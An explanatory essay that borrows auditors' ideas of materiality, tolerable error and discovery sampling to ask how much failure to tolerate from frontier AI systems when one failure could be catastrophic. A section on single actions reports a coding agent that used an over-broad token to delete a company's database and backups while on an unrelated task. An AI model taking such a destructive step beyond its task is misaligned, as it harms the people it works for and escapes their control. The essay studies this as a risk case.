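# Materiality and tolerable error when a single AI failure can be catastrophic

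## How financial auditors decide how much error to tolerate

Materiality is the threshold financial auditors use to separate errors that matter from errors they can let stand. A large company records an enormous number of transactions in a year, some of them wrongly, and an auditor who insisted on perfect accounts would never finish. Auditors therefore accept small errors, provided the total stays below the level at which a reader of the accounts might decide something differently. People who assess advanced AI systems face a related question, since every such system sometimes fails and somebody has to decide which failures to accept. The comparison is harder to apply when one failure could do immense harm by itself, such as an AI system giving someone serious help with a biological weapon or taking an irreversible action.

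Many countries take their audit rules from the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies, such as Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), adopt these standards, often with few changes. Audits of American listed companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) separate standards, which rest on the same ideas. The definitions may change soon, because the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision of the materiality standard, ISA 320, to begin in 2027, with a final text in 2029.

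### Misstatements and materiality

Auditors look for misstatements. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reported and what the accounting rules require, whether in an amount, a classification, the presentation or a disclosure. Misstatements can come from error or fraud, and they include missing notes to the accounts and estimates that the auditor considers unreasonable.

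The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) treats misstatements as material if they could reasonably be expected, individually or together, to influence the economic decisions people make using the financial statements. The auditor considers these readers as a group, ignoring the special needs of any one of them, and may assume that they know something about business and understand that audits work to a level of materiality. The threshold therefore depends on the readers' decisions, so a $500,000 error can be material in one company's accounts but not in another's.

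To set a materiality figure, auditors usually start from a percentage of a benchmark. The FRC's examples are 5% of profit before tax for a profit-oriented manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or total expenses for a not-for-profit body. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) gives the same examples in the same words in its *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026). In the United States, the Journal of Accountancy, a professional magazine, has also described 5% of normalized pretax income as the usual working level.

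These percentages are common practice, but no rule fixes them, and the FRC's text allows higher or lower ones. The choice of benchmark varies too. For the FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, academics at three British universities analysed 396 auditor's reports issued in 2021. Among the hundred largest listed companies, 46% of reports used an adjusted profit measure, such as profit before exceptional items. In the next tier down, which contains many investment vehicles, 27% used equity. Audit firms limit their partners' discretion with internal policies, and clients sometimes challenge the auditor's figure. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) describes an audit committee chair who asked for a lower materiality than the auditor had proposed.

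An error below the materiality threshold can still be material by nature, meaning that it matters because of what it is. Auditors handle ordinary errors of amount, though, mostly by adding them up.

### Why auditors set a second, lower threshold

If an auditor sets materiality at 5% of profit before tax, the threshold for a company with a profit of $20 million is $1 million. Suppose the auditor finds separate errors that each overstate profit by $60,000, and management declines to correct them. One such error is 6% of materiality, too small on its own to change anyone's view of the company. Twelve of them total $720,000, which is still below the threshold, but twenty total $1.2 million, which makes the accounts materially misstated.

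An auditor who planned only to catch individual errors of $1 million or more would miss this and would leave no room for undetected errors. Auditors therefore work to a lower figure, performance materiality. The FRC defines it as an amount below materiality that the auditor sets to reduce "aggregation risk", the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality. At 75% of materiality, the figure in the example is $750,000. The twelve errors, at $720,000, are below both thresholds.

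The gap between performance materiality and materiality allows for errors the auditor misses. Fifteen errors total $900,000, which is less than materiality but leaves only $100,000 for missed errors. The FRC requires auditors to consider revising their plan when the errors found so far approach materiality, because undetected ones could carry the true total over it. Performance materiality is a planning figure that determines which accounts to test and how large the samples should be. The final judgment compares uncorrected misstatements with materiality itself, so a total just under $750,000 does not by itself make the accounts acceptable.

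Like the 5%, the 75% is a convention. It was the most common choice in the 2021 reports the FRC examined, but one firm used 50% in more than a third of its sampled reports. At 50%, the auditor in the example would use a limit of $500,000, and nine errors would exceed it. Auditors set the figure based on what they know about the company, especially the misstatements found in earlier audits. Three firms in the FRC's 2017 review encouraged their teams to set it lower in the first year with a new client, when they know least.

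The auditor keeps a list of every misstatement found, except those that are "clearly trivial", which the FRC says are of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than materiality. The auditor must ask management to correct everything on the list. Uncorrected errors can build up from one year to the next, so the auditor must also consider those left over from earlier periods.

Auditors also cannot always offset errors in opposite directions. If a company has materially overstated its revenue, its accounts are materially misstated even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct. The FRC allows some offsetting of smaller errors within the same account, once the auditor has considered whether the account may contain other undetected errors.

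### From a sample to a whole population

Auditors rarely examine every item, so many of the errors in the running total are estimates. An auditor might check a sample of invoices and infer from it how much error the whole set contains. This requires a limit for that set, called tolerable misstatement, which is the largest monetary error the auditor will accept in the population being sampled. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) defines it as performance materiality applied to one sampling procedure, and allows it to be equal to or lower than performance materiality. In the $20 million example, the auditor could set it at $750,000 or less for the invoices.

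The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, illustrates projection with a simple case. An auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, which gives a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000 in it. The auditor divides $3,000 by one twentieth, the fraction of items sampled, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. An error as large as those in the earlier example might therefore be projected from only $3,000 of observed errors.

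Other projection methods can give different results. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a study of seven large firms' methods, describes two that the firms use. The difference method multiplies the average error per item by the number of items, which here gives $60 times 1,000, or $60,000 again. The ratio method calculates error as a share of the sample's recorded value and applies that share to the population's recorded value. If the 50 sampled items have a recorded value of $100,000 and the whole population $1.5 million, the error rate is 3% and the projected error falls to $45,000. The two results differ because the sampled items are larger than average.

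The auditor then compares the projection with tolerable misstatement, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the true error. The PCAOB gives the example of a $1 million account balance with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the projected error is $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true error is within the limit, but not if the projection is close to $50,000, because a slightly unlucky sample could easily produce that figure when the true error is over the limit.

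The FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly, and leave it out of the projection, only in "extremely rare" circumstances. They must first do extra work that shows with a high degree of certainty that the error does not represent the rest of the population. Even then, they must still count the error's own effect if nobody corrects it.

The samples behind these conclusions are small. The FRC entered the same case into the seven firms' calculators: a population worth £31.5 million, performance materiality of £1.2 million, a significant risk of error and no assurance from other tests. The resulting sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79 items.

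### Tolerating failures in a company's own controls

An auditor can also test a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch errors. A typical control requires a manager to approve every payment, and each payment made without approval is a deviation. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate of deviation at which the auditor can still rely on the control.

An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control, and has little other evidence about it, might accept a failure rate of 5% or less, according to the PCAOB. One who plans to rely on it less might accept 10% or more. The rates can be this high because a control failure usually doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. A payment that nobody approved may still be proper and correctly recorded, so misstatements should be less common than control failures.

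To test against a 5% limit, an auditor might examine 60 payments. If all 60 carry the approval, the PCAOB considers that enough to conclude that the true rate probably does not exceed 5%. If the control failed 5% of the time, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no deviations. Two or more deviations among the 60 may lead the auditor to the opposite conclusion. Most of the firms in the FRC's sampling review plan for no deviations. Two allow for one and increase the sample from 25 items to 40 to compensate.

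### Reasonable assurance

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) defines as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". They reach it by collecting evidence until audit risk, the chance that they give the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, is low enough to accept.

The standards don't put a number on "reasonable", but firms need numbers to choose their samples. The FRC found that firms generally want 90% to 95% confidence where the risk of error is significant, and 33% to 50% where it is low.

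The sample does not have to carry this alone. In an appendix, the PCAOB sets out a model in which audit risk is the product of four separate risks:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Inherent risk (IR) is the risk of material error in the accounts before any controls operate. CR is the risk that the company's controls miss the error, AP the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD the risk that the detailed tests on the sample miss it too. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%. Suppose also that the controls would miss half of material errors, and the other procedures would miss 30% of those. TD is then 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. The auditor can accept a one-in-three chance that the detailed tests miss a material error because the controls and other procedures should already have caught most such errors.

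The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently, and most of the inputs are auditors' judgments expressed as percentages. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula. Practice can be even less rigorous. In a generic illustration of firms' methods, the FRC shows an auditor adding 60% confidence from controls to 30% from sampling to reach a required 90%. Multiplying the corresponding risks would give 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, leaving 72% confidence.

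The PCAOB justifies accepting some of this uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that could follow from a wrong conclusion based on a sample. In the rare cases where that balance does not justify any uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

### Three terms from AI safety

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. Such models write text and computer code, answer scientific questions, and work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks by operating software themselves. One model may serve millions of people, and its developer cannot list in advance everything they will ask of it.

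A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. These policies generally describe capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic training real help in making a biological weapon. Developers write their own frameworks, whereas auditors work to standards set by an outside body.

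A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms long before anyone proposed them for AI. The argument starts from one main claim, for example that a model with certain safeguards will not enable a mass-casualty attack, and divides it into smaller claims that tests or analysis can support. A safety case must also define "safe enough", without the percentage of profit that financial auditors can use as a starting point.

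## Why adding up errors fails when one failure is catastrophic

An auditor who adds up twenty errors of $60,000 and compares the total with materiality assumes that all the errors can be measured in money, that each is small relative to the total, that the people who use the accounts care about the total, and that whoever finds an error can still correct it. These assumptions hold for most bookkeeping mistakes and many AI errors, but not for a catastrophic failure, which is a single event whose harm is unacceptable by itself and cannot be offset by good performance elsewhere.

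### The assumptions behind the total

Most items in the accounts have a money value, so an auditor can add the error from an unrecorded invoice to the error from overvalued inventory. But some misstatements can't be measured in money, such as a bank's inaccurate description of its policy for managing capital. The FRC says that misstatements of this kind "cannot be added together" as amounts can, although the auditor must still judge them both individually and together with the other misstatements.

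AI failures often have no common unit, as with a wrong tax figure, an insult to a customer and useful advice to someone building a weapon. Heavy industry has the same difficulty. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that companies can express a financial risk as an expected loss, the cost of an event multiplied by its probability. They usually sort injuries into categories instead, such as first aid, hospitalization and death. Many industries choose not to put a price on a death, though doing so would let them add it to their other losses.

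Even with a common unit, adding up errors works badly if one harm can dwarf all the others. Suppose a model answers a million questions, and one answer in a thousand contains a mistake that costs somebody $10. The expected cost is $10,000, and 95% of the time the actual cost will be within about 6% of that. Suppose a second model makes no small mistakes, but each answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected cost of a million answers is again $10,000. The actual cost will almost certainly be zero, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will be $10 billion or more. Despite this difference, both models would pass or fail any given limit on expected cost. Sampling wouldn't reveal the second model's risk either, since 10,000 sampled answers would contain about ten small mistakes from the first model and almost certainly no disaster from the second.

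Auditors focus on the total because investors do. Someone deciding whether to buy shares wants to know the company's profit, and a $60,000 error in a $20 million figure won't change their decision. But AI failures can harm people who never used the system. If a failure contributes to an epidemic, the victims gain nothing from the millions of good answers the model gave other people, so its average performance doesn't matter to them. Auditors already accept a mild version of the principle that good results don't cancel bad ones when they refuse to let an overstated expense offset a materially overstated revenue.

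Auditing also allows time to correct errors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the American standard on evaluating audit results, auditors must report errors to management promptly enough for management to correct them, and must then check the corrections. If an error gets through, the company can restate its accounts later. Investors who lost money by trading on the wrong figures can be compensated, at least in principle, but people who have died cannot.

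Operators also have to notice a failure before they can correct it. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators see in the normal course of work, from hidden ones. A flat tyre is an evident failure, but a driver may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. Operators can usually fix an evident failure in time, unless it is "utterly catastrophic", because by then the damage is done. If a filter for dangerous requests has a hidden failure, its operators may learn of it only when someone makes such a request.

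### Limiting the worst event

The two ways of setting a limit are easy to write down. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the harms from separate failures, and M is the materiality threshold, an auditor's rule is:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ M

A rule on the worst event requires each individual harm to stay below some catastrophic level C. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example from safety engineering: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A system misses this goal if a single failure kills someone, even if it works safely the rest of the time. Engineers often meet such goals by adding backups, so that one broken part is not enough to kill anyone.

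The auditor applies the rule to a year that is over, using errors already in the books. In that setting, if no harm is negative and the total stays below M, no single harm can exceed M. But a developer has to decide before releasing a model, when the harms are only possibilities, so the total becomes an expected total. Multiplying by a small enough probability can then make any harm look acceptable, as it did with the $10 billion disaster.

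M also grows with the business. If M is 5% of profit, a company that earns ten times as much may leave ten times as much error in its accounts. That is reasonable because its investors have ten times as much profit to judge. The same rule would be odd for catastrophic AI failures, because it would allow a developer whose model does ten times as much good to cause ten times as many epidemics.

Nobody can promise in advance that the worst event will never happen, so a rule against it usually becomes a limit on the probability that it happens at least once. That probability depends heavily on how many times people use the system.

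### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that every use of a system has the same probability, p, of causing a catastrophic failure. Suppose also that the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. The chance that one use passes safely is 1 − p. The chance that N uses all pass safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

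P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is one million, (1 − p)^N is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance is below 100% because a million uses produce one failure on average, with none in some runs and two or more in others. When p is very small, the chance is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends on the product of N and p.

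| Number of uses | p = one in a million | p = one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3 million | 95% | 3.0% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |

The auditor's test of 60 payments for missing approvals uses the same formula. An auditor can tolerate finding a deviation in that test because it usually does little damage and gives useful information about the rate, whereas a catastrophic failure has already caused the disaster the first time it is observed.

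A developer who wanted no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million over a million uses, or one in 100 billion over a billion uses. A rate of one in a million would be too high in either case, even though it is 50,000 times lower than the 5% that an auditor might accept from a company's controls. Showing that a rate is low enough is a separate problem.

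Treating AI failures as independent is a strong assumption, because all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and a user who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards can reuse or share it. The PCAOB likewise does not let auditors assume that an error is isolated, and the FRC gives common reasons why others may exist: a control has broken down, or the company has applied a bad assumption widely.

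If the average failure rate stays the same, clustering makes it less likely that any failure occurs in a given number of uses. Suppose that failures happen once per million uses on average, but arrive in bursts of 100. A million uses will then produce an average of only 0.01 bursts, so the chance of any failure is about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, but a burst that does occur brings 100 failures.

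Whatever the pattern of failures, the chance of at least one can never exceed N times p. A developer who knew that p was one in 100 million could therefore put the risk over a million uses at 1% or less without assuming independence. Someone who cites the 63% figure to argue that a catastrophe is likely must assume independence or something close to it.

The value of p also depends on who is using the system. The average failure rate among ordinary customers poorly predicts the rate when somebody is trying to cause a failure. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure, a thousand attempts give the same 63% chance of at least one.

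### What counts as one failure

In the formula, p is the probability of the catastrophe, but testers more often measure the probability of a bad answer, which can be very different. If a model gives out information about biology that its developer forbids, the person who asked still has to understand the answer, obtain materials and do difficult physical work before they can cause a catastrophe. The usual measure of this kind of danger is uplift, which is how much using a model increases someone's ability to do harm.

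The largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory ran in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modeled the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

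Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. The success rate in growing cells was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

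The main result is only weak evidence that models give no uplift. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models are also old now. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations. It found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and concluded that a new trial could find more uplift.

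AI has already had a much larger effect on work done at a computer than it had in the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review, describes that trial alongside a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

The study behind that figure, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), was fairly small. It had 10 people from outside the sciences for the written tasks and 47 with scientific backgrounds for the programming tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the contrast between the two results suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

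Participants in the laboratory trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. If one of them had been a terrorist who succeeded, it would be hard to identify a single answer as the catastrophic failure. Many of the answers might have looked harmless on their own, as each $60,000 error does, and a reviewer who judged them one at a time could pass them all. The auditor's running list is useful if it follows one user or one project, but there is still no unit in which to add up the entries.

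It makes more sense to count attempts to cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups try to build a weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI. The formula gives a 2.0% chance that at least one succeeds. If a model doubles each group's chance, that rises to 3.9%. N is now 20, however many millions of answers the model gives to everyone else, and the developer is responsible for the extra 1.9 percentage points of risk. Forecasters reasoned similarly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, predicting that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

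### When one action is enough

An AI agent with access to real systems can do its damage in a single step. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire working database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, also deleted the backups.

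Railway restored the data within days, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had at first understood from Railway that it could not restore the database or any backups. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

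Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it decided that a deletion would help. On the user's machine, it found an access token with control over the whole account, far more than the task required. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disaster, and the backups had only looked unavailable in its user interface. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

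One command did the damage, but only because several things were already wrong. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. He pointed to the missing confirmation step, the broad access token, and the backups stored on the same volume as the live data. Those systems also determined whether the action could be reversed. A week later, the same command from the same agent would have been a nuisance that someone could undo within two days.

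The loss of a car rental database, though not a catastrophe for society, shows that an agent's failure can fit the formula better than weapons uplift does, because a single action can cause all the harm. For an agent that can delete data, N is the number of times it could send a delete command, and p is the chance each time that it sends one wrongly and no backup or delay saves the data.

### Which errors can still go into a total

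Most AI errors are nothing like this, and a defender of ordinary materiality has a good argument that auditors can assess them with existing methods. Suppose the company with a $20 million profit uses an AI system to read 100,000 invoices a year. If the system misreads 1% of them and each mistake leads to a $40 overpayment, the total is $40,000, far below the $750,000 of performance materiality in the earlier example. The company can find many of the mistakes by checking a sample and can ask its suppliers for the money back.

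A rule about the worst event would be useless for a system that processes invoices if it applied to every mistake. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 invoices is almost certain to include at least one error, so a company that tolerated none could not use the system, or human clerks, who also make mistakes.

The defender is right about these errors, but we need a way to recognise them. Sorting them by subject doesn't work, because errors on the same subject can differ greatly in the harm they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, lists false medical information and faulty code alongside the use of AI as a weapon among the failures that developers need to prevent. Yet wrong medical advice may only waste a few dollars on a vitamin, or it can kill someone by getting a drug dose wrong. A bug that matters little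 in a restaurant's website is serious in the software of an insulin pump.

Whether an error can be added to a total depends on the worst outcome that could credibly follow from it. MIRI's engineer describes the oil industry's convention, which treats an exploding reactor as a credible scenario but not a meteor strike on the plant. If the worst credible outcome is a modest loss that money can make good, and someone is likely to find the error in time to do so, the error can go into a total. If the worst credible outcome is catastrophic, the error needs its own limit, even if the usual result is harmless. The misread invoices can therefore go into a total, but advice that could help someone produce a biological weapon needs its own limit, even though nearly everyone who receives it will do nothing dangerous with it.

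An unwanted data deletion can be a minor error or a catastrophe, and engineers can influence which it is. If deletions take effect only after 48 hours and the agent cannot reach the backup, the mistake wastes some time and can be added up with other minor errors, such as misread invoices. Without those safeguards, the same deletion at a hospital could kill people.

Small errors also need watching when they share a cause. A model that gives a million people the same slightly bad diet advice might never cause a single catastrophe, and each answer would pass a rule that limits only the worst single event. The combined harm could still be very large, and people would see it only by adding it up.

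## How auditors treat items where one error is too many

Auditors may refuse to let an error stand if it is material by nature, however small the amount, rather than just adding it to the running total of errors. A catastrophic AI failure calls for similar treatment, so it matters how auditors recognise such errors and how well they can find them.

### Small errors with large consequences

The best-known American guidance comes from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor leave the errors uncorrected because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning. They accepted a 5% rule of thumb as a first step, but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature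 or the law". The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a Commission rule.

The staff listed circumstances that can make a small error material. The error might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keep the company within the terms of a loan, raise managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction.

Suppose a company with revenue of $100 million lost $20,000 last year. Five percent of that loss is only $1,000, so the auditor might use revenue as the benchmark instead and set materiality at $500,000. An error of $60,000 is only 12% of materiality, but it could turn the loss into a reported profit of $40,000, and some investors would treat a profitable company very differently from one that loses money.

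The PCAOB says that an illegal payment, even of a trivial amount, could be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. For instance, a company could lose a $50 million contract over a $20,000 bribe.

ISA 450, the international standard on evaluating misstatements, has a similar list. The list in New Zealand's version, the XRB's *Evaluation of Misstatements Identified during the Audit* (2011), includes errors that affect compliance with regulations, increase managers' pay or involve people connected to management. It doesn't specifically mention illegal payments or errors that turn a loss into a profit, though it does include errors that mask a change in earnings. An auditor who finds one of the listed errors may still judge it immaterial.

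Some of this carries over to AI. The SEC's staff want auditors to consider each error separately before considering them all together, which is the right order when one failure could be catastrophic. But the errors on these lists matter mostly because they could change an investor's view of the company. The staff expressly did not address whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. Anyone applying the idea to AI would have to consider what matters to the people at risk rather than to investors, and then decide which failures belong on the list. Public-sector auditing is a closer model, because the XRB recognises that public interest and accountability can make an item material by nature in that sector.

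Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor who discovers an illegal act to inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, whether or not the act has a material effect on the accounts. Clearly inconsequential acts are exempt. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and require staff to report any answer that gives real help with a weapon, without first estimating the harm.

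A small error can also be evidence of a larger problem. If senior managers are involved in a misstatement, the PCAOB requires the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud even when the amount is small. Likewise, one dangerous answer shows that a model's safeguards can fail, even if the person who received it did nothing with it.

### Why auditors cannot find all of them

ISA 320 is the auditing standard on materiality. Its Australian version, *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009) from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), states that it is "not practicable" to plan tests that would catch "all misstatements" whose nature alone could make them material. The earlier British text, the FRC's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009), omits "all", which makes the claim stronger. In the later wording, auditors are also asked to consider the nature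 of possible misstatements in disclosures when they design their tests.

One reason for the limit is that auditors usually design their tests to find large amounts. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a common method, dollar-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value. Suppose an auditor uses it to choose 75 items from payments worth $30 million. The auditor in effect picks one dollar in every $400,000 and examines the payment that contains it. Any payment of $400,000 or more is certain to be selected, but a $5,000 bribe has a one-in-80 chance, and a bribe that nobody recorded cannot be selected at all.

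An auditor who examines every payment may still miss an error. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, calls this nonsampling risk, which covers all the ways an auditor can go wrong other than by drawing an unrepresentative sample. An auditor may look at a bribe and accept it as a consulting fee, or may choose a test that cannot reveal the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in the company's books won't uncover debts that the company left out. AI testers face both problems. A reviewer without training in biology may not recognise a dangerous answer, and a review of past conversations can't show how the model would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

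Auditors can accept this gap because their main task is to catch misstatements that are large in total. For someone worried about a catastrophic AI failure, the errors in the gap are the main concern. Auditors also rely partly on warning signs. The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) covers violations that relate more to a company's operations than to its financial reporting. Auditors must be aware that these may have occurred, but they have to carry out specific procedures only once they learn of specific information about a possible violation. A catastrophic AI failure might happen before any such information appears.

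AI testers have one advantage over auditors. An auditor can find only the bribes that a company has paid, but a tester can ask a model for weapon instructions in a thousand different ways and see how it responds. Testers can therefore design tests for a failure that someone has anticipated, though no set of tests will cover every failure that could matter.

When auditors know in advance which items could each contain an unacceptable error, they can examine all of them. The PCAOB expects this for items where the auditor judges that accepting sampling risk is not justified, such as those that could individually contain an error as large as tolerable misstatement. In an AICPA example, a company has added $2 million of fixed assets, with five large additions totaling $1.6 million and 400 small ones totaling $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large additions and decide separately whether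 to sample the rest.

A company that uses an AI agent can do something similar by requiring a person to approve every deletion while checking only a sample of the agent's other work. This is possible because deletions are easy to identify before they happen. But nobody can list every dangerous answer a chatbot might give, and a filter that screens every answer can still miss one.

### Discovery sampling

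Sometimes an auditor has to sample even though a single error would be serious, such as when checking a company's 200,000 payments for forged approvals. Discovery sampling is meant for such cases. The AICPA defines it as a way to calculate how many items an auditor must examine to have a chosen probability of seeing at least one instance of something that occurs at a specified rate.

The calculation reuses the formula for the chance of at least one failure. If a proportion p of the payments have forged approvals, all n payments in a random sample are genuine with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery needs to reduce this to 5%:

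(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and therefore:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For a rate of 1%, it is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. The first result explains why 60 payments were enough in the PCAOB's example of a control with a 5% limit. Replacing 0.05 with another probability gives the sample sizes for other levels of confidence:

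| Rate to detect | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Rates far below 1% require much larger samples.

Auditors used to have trouble measuring uncertainty when a sample contained no errors. The usual formulas estimate uncertainty from the spread of the errors in the sample, so an error-free sample gives an uncertainty of zero, as though the auditor had checked everything. According to the National Academies, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented a method in 1963 that still gave a reasonable estimate for such samples. Discovery sampling avoids the problem by starting from an assumed error rate.

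The name "discovery sampling" can mislead, however, because the method is good at finding an occurrence only when there are many to find. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes its purpose as finding out whether the population contains at least one occurrence. If exactly one of 1,000 payments is forged, a sample of 299 has a 29.9% chance of including it. The auditor would need to examine 950 payments to have a 95% chance.

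Testers also have to define the failure narrowly. The test works for forged approvals because there should be almost none, but ordinary errors can be more common. In 55 sets of audited receivables described by the National Academies, the median error rate was 2.4%, though this may not be typical because researchers chose the sets for their many errors. At that rate, a sample of 59 items would include at least one error 76% of the time, so an auditor who treated every error as a discovery would raise the alarm in most audits.

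The same applies to AI. A tester who counts any factual mistake as a failure will find one almost immediately, so the test has to look for something specific, such as usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. If the tester reads 299 randomly chosen conversations and finds no such instructions, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations contain them. It is much weaker evidence about people who are trying to get them, because a random sample may include no such people.

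### Rejecting the whole lot

Factory inspectors use a rule that sounds stricter. Under a zero-acceptance plan, an inspector examines a sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and rejects the whole lot if the sample contains a single defect. *SQAR 39* (2021), from the American weapons manufacturer General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, states the rule as "1 Defect = Rejection of entire lot." The American military specification *MIL-C-13864B(EA)* has the same rule. It classes a characteristic of a product as critical if a defect in it is likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to stop a major piece of equipment from doing its job.

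GD-OTS requires inspectors to check critical characteristics on every item and allows sampling only for less serious ones. The company evidently does not consider a zero-acceptance sample good enough when one defect could be dangerous.

Zero-acceptance plans can be quite lenient. Levinson (2018) writes in *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling* that they need far less inspection than the corresponding standard plans, which may tolerate some defects, and that they suit suppliers who are extremely confident in their quality. In an example of Levinson's that Anthony Chirico discusses in a reader comment on the article, the inspector checks 15 items, and a lot with 4% defective items has a 54% chance of passing. An inspector who checked 100 items and allowed up to one defect would pass the same lot only about 9% of the time.

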